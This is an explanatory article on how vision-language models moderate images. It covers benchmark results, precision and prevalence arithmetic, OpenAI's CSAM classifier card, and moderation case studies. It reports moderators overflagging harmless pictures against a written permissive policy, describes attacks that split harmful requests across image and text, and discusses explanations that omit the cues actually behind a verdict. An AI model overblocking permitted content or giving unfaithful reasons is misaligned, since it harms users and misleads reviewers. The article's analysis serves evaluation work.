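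Hateful memes require a model to read the words on a picture together with the picture. "Our new neighbours have arrived" is a friendly caption for a family carrying boxes and a hateful one for a swarm of rats. No model in the comparison reached 0.88 on this test. Bai and colleagues call it the hardest of their image tests for every model, but by their own figures every model did worse on the UnsafeBench pictures. (Comparisons between columns are rough in any case, because F1 depends on the share of forbidden pictures in each test.)

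They also made a set of attacks that includes harmful requests split between a picture and a separate message, each of which looks harmless alone. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, caught 27% of the harmful examples, while SingGuard-8B caught 92%. SingGuard had an advantage because its training data contained requests split in the same way.

F1 also doesn't measure how often a moderator will stop harmless pictures. Singh and colleagues tested this by running Nemotron on three collections made for other purposes and counting every flag as a false positive. Nemotron flagged 3.0% of the examples in MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, 6.0% of the scanned documents in DocVQA and 0.1% of the educational diagrams in AI2D. Scanned forms can look like private records, which may be why DocVQA had the highest rate. The three collections are mostly charts, forms and diagrams,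 so the low rates don't show how Nemotron would handle the kind of picture that caused trouble in the nudity audits, such as a clothed woman eating lunch.

### Changing the picture or the rule

A more decisive test uses pictures and rules for which a model that relies on its learned sense of "unsafe" gives the wrong answer. To build the benchmark SafeEditBench, Piao and colleagues took about 60 unsafe pictures and used Google's image editor to change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled both versions under each of the five policies.

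The most permissive policy gives the clearest measure of how often a model follows its training instead of the written policy. The annotators counted every picture as safe under it, so any flag counts as an error. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another general model from Alibaba, flagged 53% of the pictures, the specialised moderator LlavaGuard-7B flagged 51%, and the general model GLM-4V flagged all of them. A few of these flags may be defensible, because the policy permits all speech but mentions exceptions for incitement and targeted harassment. An early Llama Guard model got every picture right under this policy, but it scored zero under three of the other four policies because it flagged almost nothing.

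Piao and colleagues conclude that models cope with conventional policies but fail on strange ones, which their figures don't support very well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 0.37 under one of the two conventional policies and 0.71 under the other, but it also reached 0.70 under the strictest policy. Much of this pattern could come from differences in the share of pictures each policy forbids. Under the strictest policy, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.74, higher than any of the 11 models in the main comparison. The benchmark also scores each picture separately, so it doesn't show how often a model got both versions of the same picture right.

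Their own model, SafeGuard-VL, is trained in two stages. It first learns to describe what is unsafe in about 100,000 pictures, without giving verdicts. It is then trained to give verdicts under a supplied policy through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct verdicts. On UnsafeBench, this training raised F1 from 0.417 to 0.722. On SafeEditBench, the best variant averaged 0.494, hardly better than the starting model's 0.487.

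Training on a single policy can make a model worse at following others. When Piao and colleagues trained a model on only the permissive policy, using ordinary supervised learning, it labeled everything safe whatever policy it was given. QwenGuard-7B, which other researchers had trained on one fixed list of categories, scored 0.846 on the test for that list but only 0.328 on SafeEditBench. QwenGuard-7B flagged an antique revolver in a museum display under a policy that expressly allowed historical exhibits. It also responded to a multiple-choice question about the number of approaching cars in a street scene with a safety assessment instead of a letter.

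*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models judge the same picture correctly when the rules change. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases built from 265 pictures. Each case comes with seven rules, covering areas such as nudity, violence and privacy, and the picture is unsafe if it breaks any of them. One nudity rule allows exposed bodies in medical and educational settings, while another forbids them everywhere, so the right verdict on an anatomy photograph depends on which rule applies. Verdicts are scored in pairs that share a picture but differ in a rule, and a model gets credit only if both are right. Guessing each verdict at random would score 25%.

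| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.706 | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.578 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.398 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.206 | 52.6% | 4.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 0.592 | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.769 | 78.1% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised moderator, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, yet it followed the change of rule in only 3.2% of pairs. It could get that F1 by flagging most pictures regardless of the rule.

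The table also gives a rough estimate of how often each model gave the same verdict twice in a pair, despite the change. The right verdicts in a pair are opposites, so exactly one of two matching verdicts is right. If a model is about as accurate on the pairs as on the whole test, the share of these pairs is twice the difference between its accuracy and its pair score. That is about 45% for GPT-5.4, 47% for Gemini 3 Flash, 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nearly all pairs for GuardReasoner-VL-3B. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

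PolicyShiftGuard does well because Song and colleagues trained it on such pairs. For each pair they added a term to the loss:

max(0, m − [s(forbidding rule) − s(permitting rule)])

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe" on the same picture under each rule, and m is the minimum gap required between the two scores. With a margin of 2 and scores of 3.0 and 2.5, the loss is 1.5, and it reaches zero once the scores are at least 2 apart. A model that recognises nudity perfectly but doesn't use the rule gives the picture the same score under both rules, so its loss stays at 2. When Song and colleagues left this term out, the model's F1 fell from 0.769 to 0.592.

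Some of the improvement may still come from memorisation. The 7B model was right on 73.8% of pairs under the kind of policy it had trained on and 70.4% under policies with new definitions. A smaller version dropped from 79.0% to 50.5%. The labels are also imperfect. Three vision-language models described each picture, and a program applied the rules to their descriptions. People who judged the same cases agreed with the labels 88% to 90% of the time.

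Bai and colleagues tested separately whether models enforce new rules and whether they stop enforcing old ones. These tests come from their work on conversations, so the figures aren't for pictures alone. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 38% of the time when a new rule forbade something normally acceptable, and 74% of the time when normally forbidden content broke none of the rules in force. SingGuard, with its reasoning switched on, was right 57% and 72% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B also caught only 52% of the content that was unsafe under both the usual policy and the new one, so its errors on new prohibitions come partly from a general lean towards "safe" and not only from a failure to read the new rules.

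### Exceptions and conditions

Real policies say when a prohibition applies and what overrides it. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 93 elementary rules and 92 relations between them from the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. For example, an exception for content that condemns sexual violence overrides the general ban on depicting it. Another kind of relation is a condition, such as a ban on a scene that applies only if the user shares it to celebrate or mock the violence. The benchmark applies these rules to 2,166 pictures with accompanying text.

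| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Say which elementary rules the case meets | 0.693 | 0.912 |
| Say how the rules affect one another | 0.648 | 0.867 |
| Say whether there is enough information to decide | 0.645 | 0.889 |
| Give the right verdict in every context supplied | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The first three rows give the F1 score averaged over the possible answers. For the last row, Lu and colleagues told the model the audience (the general public or children) and the post's purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety). They counted the cases in which it gave the right verdict every time the context changed. The expert figures are averages for two people on a subset of the cases.

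LlavaGuard-7B was the best of the models at recognising rules about visible content, with an F1 of 0.837, but it scored only 0.359 on rules about purpose. It scored zero at identifying when one rule overrides another, as when an exception for first-aid lessons allows a photograph of an injury. That task uses only the text of the policy, so better vision wouldn't help.

### Stated reasons and real causes

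A moderation model's explanation may be true of the picture without being what led to the verdict. A model that writes "the picture shows exposed buttocks, which the policy forbids" seems more accountable than one that outputs only a score of 0.93, but it may be less accountable than it seems.

The way these models are trained gives little assurance that their explanations lead to their verdicts. The moderation model GuardReasoner-Omni (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learned to reason from explanations written by larger models that had already been given the correct labels. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts in the right format, with a penalty for long-winded explanations when the verdicts were correct. The reward did not depend on whether the explanation led to the verdict. Bai and colleagues warn that once SingGuard has written its initial "safe" or "unsafe", the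 reasoning that follows may only justify that word. They therefore left the first word out of the reinforcement learning update, to make it easier for later reasoning to overturn it.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested whether vision-language models mention the cues that sway them. It used 100 questions about which of two marked objects was closer to the camera, and added cues unrelated to distance. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one answer. Others were in the image, such as a printed hint or a thicker box around one object. Each question appeared once with the cue favouring the right answer and once with it favouring the wrong one. When a model's answer changed with the cue, the cue must have influenced it, and the study checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the cue.

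Models without reinforcement learning almost never mentioned the cue. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5, mentioned it much more often, but less often when it was in the picture than in the text. Some explanations contradicted their own conclusions. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that such contradictions could be a warning sign when a model doesn't mention the cue.

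These questions were about distance, not moderation, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. Still, a thicker box, like a beach or a bed in a nudity test, is an irrelevant visual cue that can change the answer. If a moderation model flags a swimsuit because of the beach, it may well cite only exposed skin in its explanation.

Changing one cue at a time can also test a model's explanation of its verdict. If the model cites exposed buttocks but gives the same verdict when they are covered, they weren't needed for that verdict. If removing a beach that the model didn't mention reverses the verdict, the explanation was incomplete.

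Written reasoning sometimes affects the verdict, but not always for the better. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on Song and colleagues' benchmark from 18.6% to 29.8% of pairs, although each verdict took about 13 seconds instead of about a tenth of a second. But when Song and colleagues trained versions of PolicyShiftGuard to reason, the 7B model's F1 was 0.646, compared with 0.769 for the version that answers directly. Lu and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.6 to reason first made it 4.4 points worse at judging whether it had enough information.

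A model's explanation can help a human reviewer even if it doesn't reflect the real cause of the model's decision, because the reviewer can check the picture for the exposed buttocks it mentions and read the rule. But such an explanation is much weaker evidence of how the model will treat the next picture.

### Pictures that don't contain the answer

Suppose the person in an intimate photograph uploads it, and so does a former partner who never had permission to share it. The two files are identical, so a model that receives only the image must give them the same score. This is as true of a perfect image model as of Yahoo's 2016 classifier. A model that picks its words partly at random might return different verdicts, but the difference would have nothing to do with consent.

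If a platform receives 1,000 uploads of such photographs, 900 with consent and 100 without, an image-only model could at best learn to give each one a score of 0.1 for "shared without consent". That is the correct probability, but it doesn't help to separate the 100 from the 900. Flagging them all would wrong 900 users, and flagging none would miss all 100 victims. (Some photographs do contain hints, such as the angle of a hidden camera. The argument applies to those that look the same either way.)

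Facts other than consent can also be missing. In RuleSafe-VL, 1,248 of the 2,166 cases can't be decided without knowing the audience or the purpose, even with the accompanying text. Lu and colleagues included these cases deliberately, so the proportion doesn't show how common they are among ordinary uploads.

A platform can find out whether a mistake comes from missing information or missing understanding by giving trained people exactly what the model received. If they can't decide the case either, the information is missing; otherwise, the model is at fault. RuleSafe-VL gives evidence of both problems. Its undecidable cases lacked a necessary fact, but models still did far worse than experts after Lu and colleagues supplied it.

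A model also needs some grasp of the rule to notice that a fact is missing. A program that always answered "not enough information" would score 0.37 on that task. Gemini 3.1 scored 0.386, GPT-5.4 scored 0.517 and the experts scored 0.889. Spelling out the elementary rules and their relations in the prompt raised models' scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8.

More labelled pictures or a larger model may improve understanding, but neither can supply a fact that isn't in the picture. To judge whether someone consented to a picture being shared, the platform needs other information, such as a complaint from the person shown. A vision-language model can take that information as text, but someone has to collect and check it, because an uploader can write "shared with permission" in a caption without having permission.

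## Calculating how often a flag is correct

A picture also can't show how common forbidden pictures are on its platform. This rate, called the prevalence, can matter as much as the model's quality when a moderator decides whether to believe a flag.

### The precision formula

Suppose people upload N images to a platform, and a share p of them are forbidden. The platform's classifier has recall r and false positive rate f. Of the pN forbidden images, it flags prN. Of the (1 − p)N harmless ones, it flags (1 − p)fN. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

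precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

If 100 of one million uploads are forbidden, a classifier with 90% recall finds 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless images, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 1.8%. If its false positive rate is 0.01%, it wrongly flags about 100 harmless images, and its precision is 47%.

The first classifier gives the right answer for 99.5% of uploads, fewer than the 99.99% a program would get right if it never flagged anything.

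Better recall would hardly help. If the first classifier caught all 100 forbidden images, its precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The reason is easier to see if we rewrite the formula as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × r / f

The left side is the number of correct flags for each wrong one. The term p / (1 − p) on the right depends on the platform's uploads, and r / f depends on the classifier. Recall can rise only from 90% to 100%, but f can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. For nine flags in ten to be correct here, f would have to be about 0.001%, or one harmless image wrongly flagged in every 100,000.

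This table shows the precision of the two classifiers at different levels of prevalence.

| Share of images that are forbidden | Precision if f = 0.5% | Precision if f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 64.5% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 15.3% | 90.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 47.4% |

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of forbidden images than ordinary uploads do, because testers need enough of them to measure recall. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test that used prompts meant to make the image generator break the rules. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the resulting images broke them, compared with 6.7% when the model reasoned first. OpenAI warns that these figures don't reflect ordinary use. A filter with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would have a precision of 98% on the standard-mode images and 93% on the others.

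The recall of OpenAI's own image filter also differed between the two sets, at 87.3% of the forbidden images in the first and 76.9% in the second. The reasoning mode turns many harmful requests into safe pictures, so the violations that remained may have been subtler. A platform that puts a vendor's r and f into the formula therefore assumes that its own uploads resemble the vendor's test pictures.

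Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a vendor tests 10,000 harmless pictures and the classifier flags none, the true rate could still be 0.03%, because a classifier with that rate would flag none of them about one time in twenty. In the example with 100 forbidden images in a million, only 23% of flags would be correct at that rate.

### Scanning everyone

Prevalence is central to the European dispute over "chat control", the critics' name for proposals to scan private messages for CSAM. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* points out that prevalence depends on whether the scanning covers a targeted group or everyone. If 1% of a targeted group's images were forbidden, the first classifier's precision would be 64.5% instead of 1.8%. The article adds that better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers would all reduce the problem.

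More than 500 scientists opposed the proposal in an open letter in September 2025. Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, a page by a campaigner against the plan, quotes their view that current detectors would make too many errors of both kinds "at the scale of hundreds of millions of users". An earlier letter from academics had predicted millions of errors a day from scanning a single app. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* asks what that estimate is based on. It also says that critics made the same argument against PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, and that the large number of false positives they predicted never occurred.

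At a false positive rate of 0.5%, an app would produce a million wrong flags a day if it scanned 200 million harmless images a day. At 0.01%, it would have to scan 10 billion. The prediction of a million wrong flags a day is therefore reasonable for a very large app with a mediocre classifier, but much less so for one with a good classifier. The experience with PhotoDNA doesn't show whether the prediction is right, because a hash match requires a near copy of a known image and can have a much lower false positive rate than a classifier.

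At a false-flag rate of 0.01%, someone who backs up 10,000 harmless photographs has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, if each photograph carries the same independent risk. In practice, the risk is probably much higher for some users, such as parents who photograph their babies in the bath. A second flag on the same account is then weaker confirmation than it seems, because if the first flag was a mistake, the same cause may have produced the second.

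### Moving the threshold

A platform can reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more forbidden images. To estimate how many, suppose the scores of harmless images form a bell curve, and the scores of forbidden images form another of the same width, centered on a higher score. Suppose also that the classifier reaches 90% recall at a false positive rate of 0.5%. This determines how far apart the curves are relative to their width, and therefore the classifier's results at every other threshold. The table shows these results for one million uploads, 100 of them forbidden, starting with the lowest threshold.

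| False positive rate | Forbidden images found | Forbidden images missed | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 90 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 78 | 22 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 56 | 44 | 100 | 36% |
| 0.001% | 34 | 66 | 10 | 77% |

Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable if the two groups' scores overlap. Raising the threshold can't give this classifier 90% recall with only 100 wrong flags, so achieving both would take a better model.

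As the threshold falls, each extra forbidden image found comes with many more wrong flags. Going from the last row to the one above it adds about four wrong flags for each extra forbidden image found. Going from a false positive rate of 0.1% to 0.5% adds more than 300. Only 0.3% of the images flagged because of that second change are forbidden, although 1.8% of all flags at the 0.5% rate are correct. A flag that barely passes the threshold therefore deserves much less trust than the average flag.

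It helps to keep a classifier's score instead of reducing it to a yes or no. Google's Content Safety API, for example, gives each image a review priority, and OpenAI explains in its developer guide that a higher priority means a higher chance of CSAM. Reviewers who start with the highest-priority images find more abuse in the same number of hours.

The precision formula applies to reviewers too, with the classifier's precision as the prevalence of forbidden images in their queue. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the forbidden images they see and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones. If the classifier sends them 90 correct flags and 5,000 wrong ones, they confirm about 86 correctly and 100 wrongly, so fewer than half of the images they confirm are forbidden. With 100 wrong flags instead of 5,000, the share rises to about 98%. Even that figure may be too high, because the harmless images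 in the queue are the ones that look most like abuse, and reviewers may wrongly confirm more than 2% of them.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new CSAM classifier. Model cards describe a model's intended use, performance and limits. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this card the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST, which makes free safety tools, is OpenAI's launch partner, and its review software works with the classifier.

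The classifier scores an image for CSAM and separately indicates whether the material may be AI-generated. OpenAI offers it free to organisations that apply and pass its vetting. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, which also helped train and evaluate the model. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that this partnership let OpenAI use restricted data from past cases.

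The card covers two kinds of evaluation. An offline evaluation runs the model on held-back labelled images, so it can measure recall directly. An online evaluation uses images from a live service, so it reflects real prevalence. According to ROOST, OpenAI explains in the card why precision can differ greatly between the two. The card also has a section on removing duplicates, which matters because a model could recognise a test image from having trained on a copy of it.

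Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

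These figures agree with each other. Suppose the old tool flags 1,000 images and 100 of them show abuse. The new one flags 520 and still finds about 100, so precision rises from 10% to 19%. Whatever the starting point, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.92.

But we can't calculate either tool's precision from the comparison alone. If the old tool's precision was 1%, the new one's is 1.9%. If the old tool's was 40%, the new one's is 77%. A platform would need very different numbers of reviewers in the two cases.

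Finding "roughly the same number" also doesn't establish recall, since both tools might find 90 of every 100 abuse images or both might find 30. To learn how many they miss, someone has to review images that neither flagged. In the earlier example, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%, only about one in 100,000 unflagged images is an abuse image the tool missed. A reviewer who checked 10,000 unflagged images at random would probably find no abuse images.

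The uploads in this evaluation came from ChatGPT, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). People upload different things to a chatbot than to a social network or a photo backup, so the reduction may differ elsewhere. AiSeek also reports OpenAI's warning that a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Newsroom America gives one result from each, but the results measure different things:

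| Company | Result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold | How much CSAM scored below that threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to one particular penalty | How many of the other flags were correct |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of image | How many harmless drawings it flagged |

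The classifier did not necessarily work almost three times as well at fal as at invideo AI. A company might respond to a correct flag with something other than a ban, or ban a user for something else it found in the account. Even if every correct flag led to a ban and no wrong one did, a difference in prevalence could explain the result. A classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% has a precision of 72% where one image in 3,500 is forbidden, and 25% where one in 27,000 is.

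fal's result is the most useful for judging a single flag. It is encouraging for such a rare category, but reviewers still didn't confirm 28 of every 100 flags in which the classifier was most confident.

### Unequal recall

OpenAI also reports results by estimated age, race and sex. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed 38.7% of the first group and 9.7% to 15.5% of the others, so it was 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abuse image tagged as showing a Black person. If the test images are representative, the classifier protects Black children much less well.

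Chance probably doesn't explain the gaps unless the group was very small. With only 100 images, the margin of error on 61.3% would be about ten percentage points either way, much less than the smallest gap of 23 points.

Rodriguez and colleagues don't propose a cause but ask OpenAI to investigate it. They note that OpenAI depends on other organisations' data, and that American racial categories don't measure physical features. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that University of Bristol researchers found a similar problem in existing tools, which often do worse on victims from underrepresented backgrounds, so the gap may be common in the field. Nobody can say whether OpenAI's gap is larger than its competitors', because the competitors don't publish model cards.

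Several causes are possible, and each would call for a different remedy. The training data may contain too few images of Black children, in which case the developers need more. The test images tagged as Black may differ in some other way, such as lighting or the type of abuse, and comparing images matched on these features would reveal that. Or the classifier may give lower scores to all images of darker-skinned people, including harmless ones, which would mean fewer wrong flags for the group but more misses. Consistent with this, the nudity classifiers in Leu and colleagues' audit flagged harmless pictures of lighter-skinned people more often, though those were different models.

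OpenAI could test for this last cause by comparing the groups' recall at the same false positive rate, as a platform can when testing a nudity classifier for bias against women. If the gap disappears, the threshold caused it, rather than a difference in how well the model recognises abuse.

The card lists other limits too. ROOST mentions that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't yet tested it on video.

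### Detecting nudity and age instead

Some vendors detect new CSAM without training on any. They combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, and flag a picture if it seems to show a naked child. One attraction is legal, since possessing abuse images is a crime in most circumstances, even for a developer. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with training on confirmed abuse images, as OpenAI did. A model trained on confirmed images can pick up more signs of abuse. It can also catch images in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, which the combined method tends to miss.

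An invented example shows where the combined method goes wrong. Suppose a million uploads include 100 abuse images, 10,000 lawful nudes of adults and 200 family pictures of unclothed babies. The nudity detector recognises 95% of nudity. The age model recognises 90% of children and takes 2% of adults for children. If their errors are independent and every abuse image shows a naked child, the system flags:

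- 86 of the abuse images (100 × 0.95 × 0.90)
- 190 of the adults (10,000 × 0.95 × 0.02)
- 171 of the baby pictures (200 × 0.95 × 0.90).

The system's precision is 19%. A better age model would reduce the 190 errors with adults, who probably include many young-looking people sharing lawful pictures of themselves. It would slightly increase the 171 errors with babies, because both models are right that those pictures show a naked child, but the pictures don't show abuse. In Boge's terms, nudity plus youth is a proxy for the concept of abuse. The proxy flags pictures that don't show abuse and misses some that do. If 30 of the 100 abuse images show no face or no explicit nudity and the system misses them all, it finds only about 60.

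Training a model on real abuse images avoids designing it to treat every picture of a naked child as abuse, but it may still learn to do so. If few of its harmless training pictures show unclothed babies, "naked child" will fit the labels almost as well as "abuse". A platform can test for this error with lawful family pictures if the parents agree. It can't use those pictures to measure recall, which requires a collection of abuse images.

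The two methods therefore require different precautions, but François and colleagues write that engineers choosing a tool usually can't find out which method a vendor uses.

### Model cards and shared tests

François and colleagues called for model cards in April 2026, seven months before OpenAI published one. François and one of those colleagues, Vinay Rao, help to run ROOST. The group counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, with Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API accounting for most of the use that platforms disclose. In their experience, organisations often give up on child-safety tools because they can't judge how well the tools work. The group wants vendors to report error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region, and separately for photographs and AI-generated images.

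They answer two objections, one of which is that publishing a model's weaknesses helps offenders evade it. They reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several layers of protection, as in computer security, so that one layer can catch what another misses. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can often repair a published flaw in days, whereas closing a gap in recall may require new training data. But a platform that knows about the gap can send more of the affected images to reviewers in the meantime.

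The other objection is that no standard test exists, so the first company to publish imperfect figures has nothing to compare them with. François and colleagues think companies should publish the figures they have. They also propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure collection of verified images. Developers would submit their models for testing and receive the results without access to the images. According to ROOST, OpenAI also uses its card to call for shared, independent tests. ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detectors.

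A shared test would measure every vendor's recall and false positive rate on the same images, and could show whether the gap for Black children is specific to OpenAI's classifier. A platform couldn't calculate from these rates alone how often its flags are correct, because that also depends on the prevalence of abuse material on the platform, which is rarely known. ROOST notes that even the national hotlines' figures reflect what companies detect and report, not how much abuse material exists.

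A platform can measure a classifier's precision without knowing the prevalence by having trained people review a random sample of its flags. With 400 flags, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. The platform should sample high-scoring and low-scoring flags separately and repeat the review whenever the model, the threshold or the mix of users changes.

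## Deciding which decisions a classifier may take alone

A platform can review a sample of flags to learn how often its classifier is right, but this doesn't establish what the platform may do because of a flag. On one view, a good enough record is all the platform needs to act, just as parents who read 40 °C on a thermometer take their child to a doctor without asking how the thermometer works. On another view, removing a post or closing an account is a judgement about a person, and whoever makes it must be able to give reasons, notice an unusual case and answer an appeal.

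### Trusting a record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the first view for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone could check. Under this view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, while one from a bad machine is only luck. They expect the account to extend to other uses of computers if there are suitable ways to establish reliability.

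The view asks for more than the thermometer suggests, because the researcher also needs grounds for calling the process reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such grounds, and each has a counterpart in moderation:

- Verification and validation check that the software does what its designers specified and that its output matches the world. A platform can compare flags with trained reviewers' decisions on its own uploads.
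- Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree, as two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy did. Classifiers trained on the same labels would be a poor test, since they may share the same mistakes.
- A history of successes and failures would include appeals and past incidents.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though Durán and Formanek think it weak on its own.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that counting right and wrong answers ignores how bad the wrong ones are. If face-recognition software nearly always picks out the right suspect but once picks out an innocent person, that error barely changes the statistics. Humphreys thought it could still be reason enough to stop calling the software reliable.

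In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) argues that whether an error should reduce trust in software depends on its cause. A one-off miscalculation is bad luck, and the software can still be considered reliable. If the same error recurs when the software runs again under similar conditions, the fault is systematic, and some reason for trusting the software was missing, mistaken or valid only in other circumstances. One of Durán's examples is NarxCare, a program that flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility that nobody who vouched for the program had considered.

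This test needs adapting for image classifiers. Most give the same picture the same score every time, so rerunning them would make every wrong flag look systematic. Testing other harmless pictures of the same kind is more useful, such as more medical photographs if the classifier wrongly flagged one.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, which defends reliabilism and applies it to medicine, argues that a reliable algorithm gives good grounds for believing its results, but that this knowledge alone cannot justify acting on them.

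### Giving reasons

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) sets out several purposes for which courts and public bodies give reasons. Reasons are part of due process, help to produce better decisions, and treat the person affected as someone who can think and respond. They also make a ruling easier to accept and can bind the decision maker in later cases. Much of the benefit comes from requiring the person deciding to find a reason before signing. When a model generates a fluent explanation after it has already output "unsafe", the user has something to read, but producing the explanation did not involve reviewing the decision.

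A reliabilist can answer that people also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and that a tired moderator with a long queue may not reconsider much either. This is a fair point about first decisions but a weaker argument against appeals, since interviewees in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) wanted accountability because fully accurate moderation is impossible at scale. They also thought that users could accept a rule they disliked if they considered the process fair.

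The disagreement narrows once a platform measures the whole procedure, including appeals, instead of only the classifier. The platform can take wrongly flagged pictures, add a fact that ought to change the verdict, such as a doctor's letter, and count how often the verdict changes. If it never does, the appeals process fails by the reliabilist's own standard. The two sides still disagree about whether someone is owed a hearing even when hearings would hardly reduce mistakes.

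### A breast cancer post

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions, and five of them showed uncovered nipples. Facebook, as Meta was then called, generally banned images of female nipples but allowed them for this purpose. Its automated system removed the post anyway. Facebook restored it in December, after the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, picked the case. The company argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the Board disagreed and published its ruling in January 2021.

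The system may have recognised the nipples correctly, but it missed the exception, even though the text and the pink design made the purpose clear. In this case the picture contained the answer, so a better model could have got it right, and a person reading the post very probably would have.

The Board made several recommendations. It asked Facebook to:

- improve its detection of text in images, so that awareness posts would not be wrongly flagged
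- tell users which rule they had broken and whether software had made the decision
- let users appeal to a person when software had removed their post for nudity
- audit a representative sample of automated removals and learn from the mistakes
- publish how many removals under each rule were automated, and how many of those people later reversed.

Meta rewrote Instagram's guidelines to list breast cancer awareness among the exceptions. It also improved its text detection and added a classifier for health content. In one 30-day period in 2023, these changes sent thousands of posts to human reviewers that the older system would have removed. The new classifier flagged doubtful cases for review, which is a safer use of an imperfect model than letting it make the final decision. It still missed some cases. The Board later took up the removal of a video that taught breast self-examination, and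 Meta restored the video only then.

### A father's photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared. But the father's phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (*New York Times*, August 2022).

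Google's software had flagged the pictures as possible new abuse material, and Google reported the father. The police got a warrant and searched his account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He couldn't tell the father by phone or email, because both had run through Google and no longer worked. The father sent Google the police report and appealed again, but the company kept the account closed. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. It said they had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, in the same account the police had searched.

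According to Hill, a human moderator at Google would have checked the pictures before the report, though the case is often described as a machine acting alone. The moderator presumably had the same input as the classifier, a close-up of a child's genitals, without the nurse's message or the prescription. Adding a human reviewer achieves little if that person is given only the same picture.

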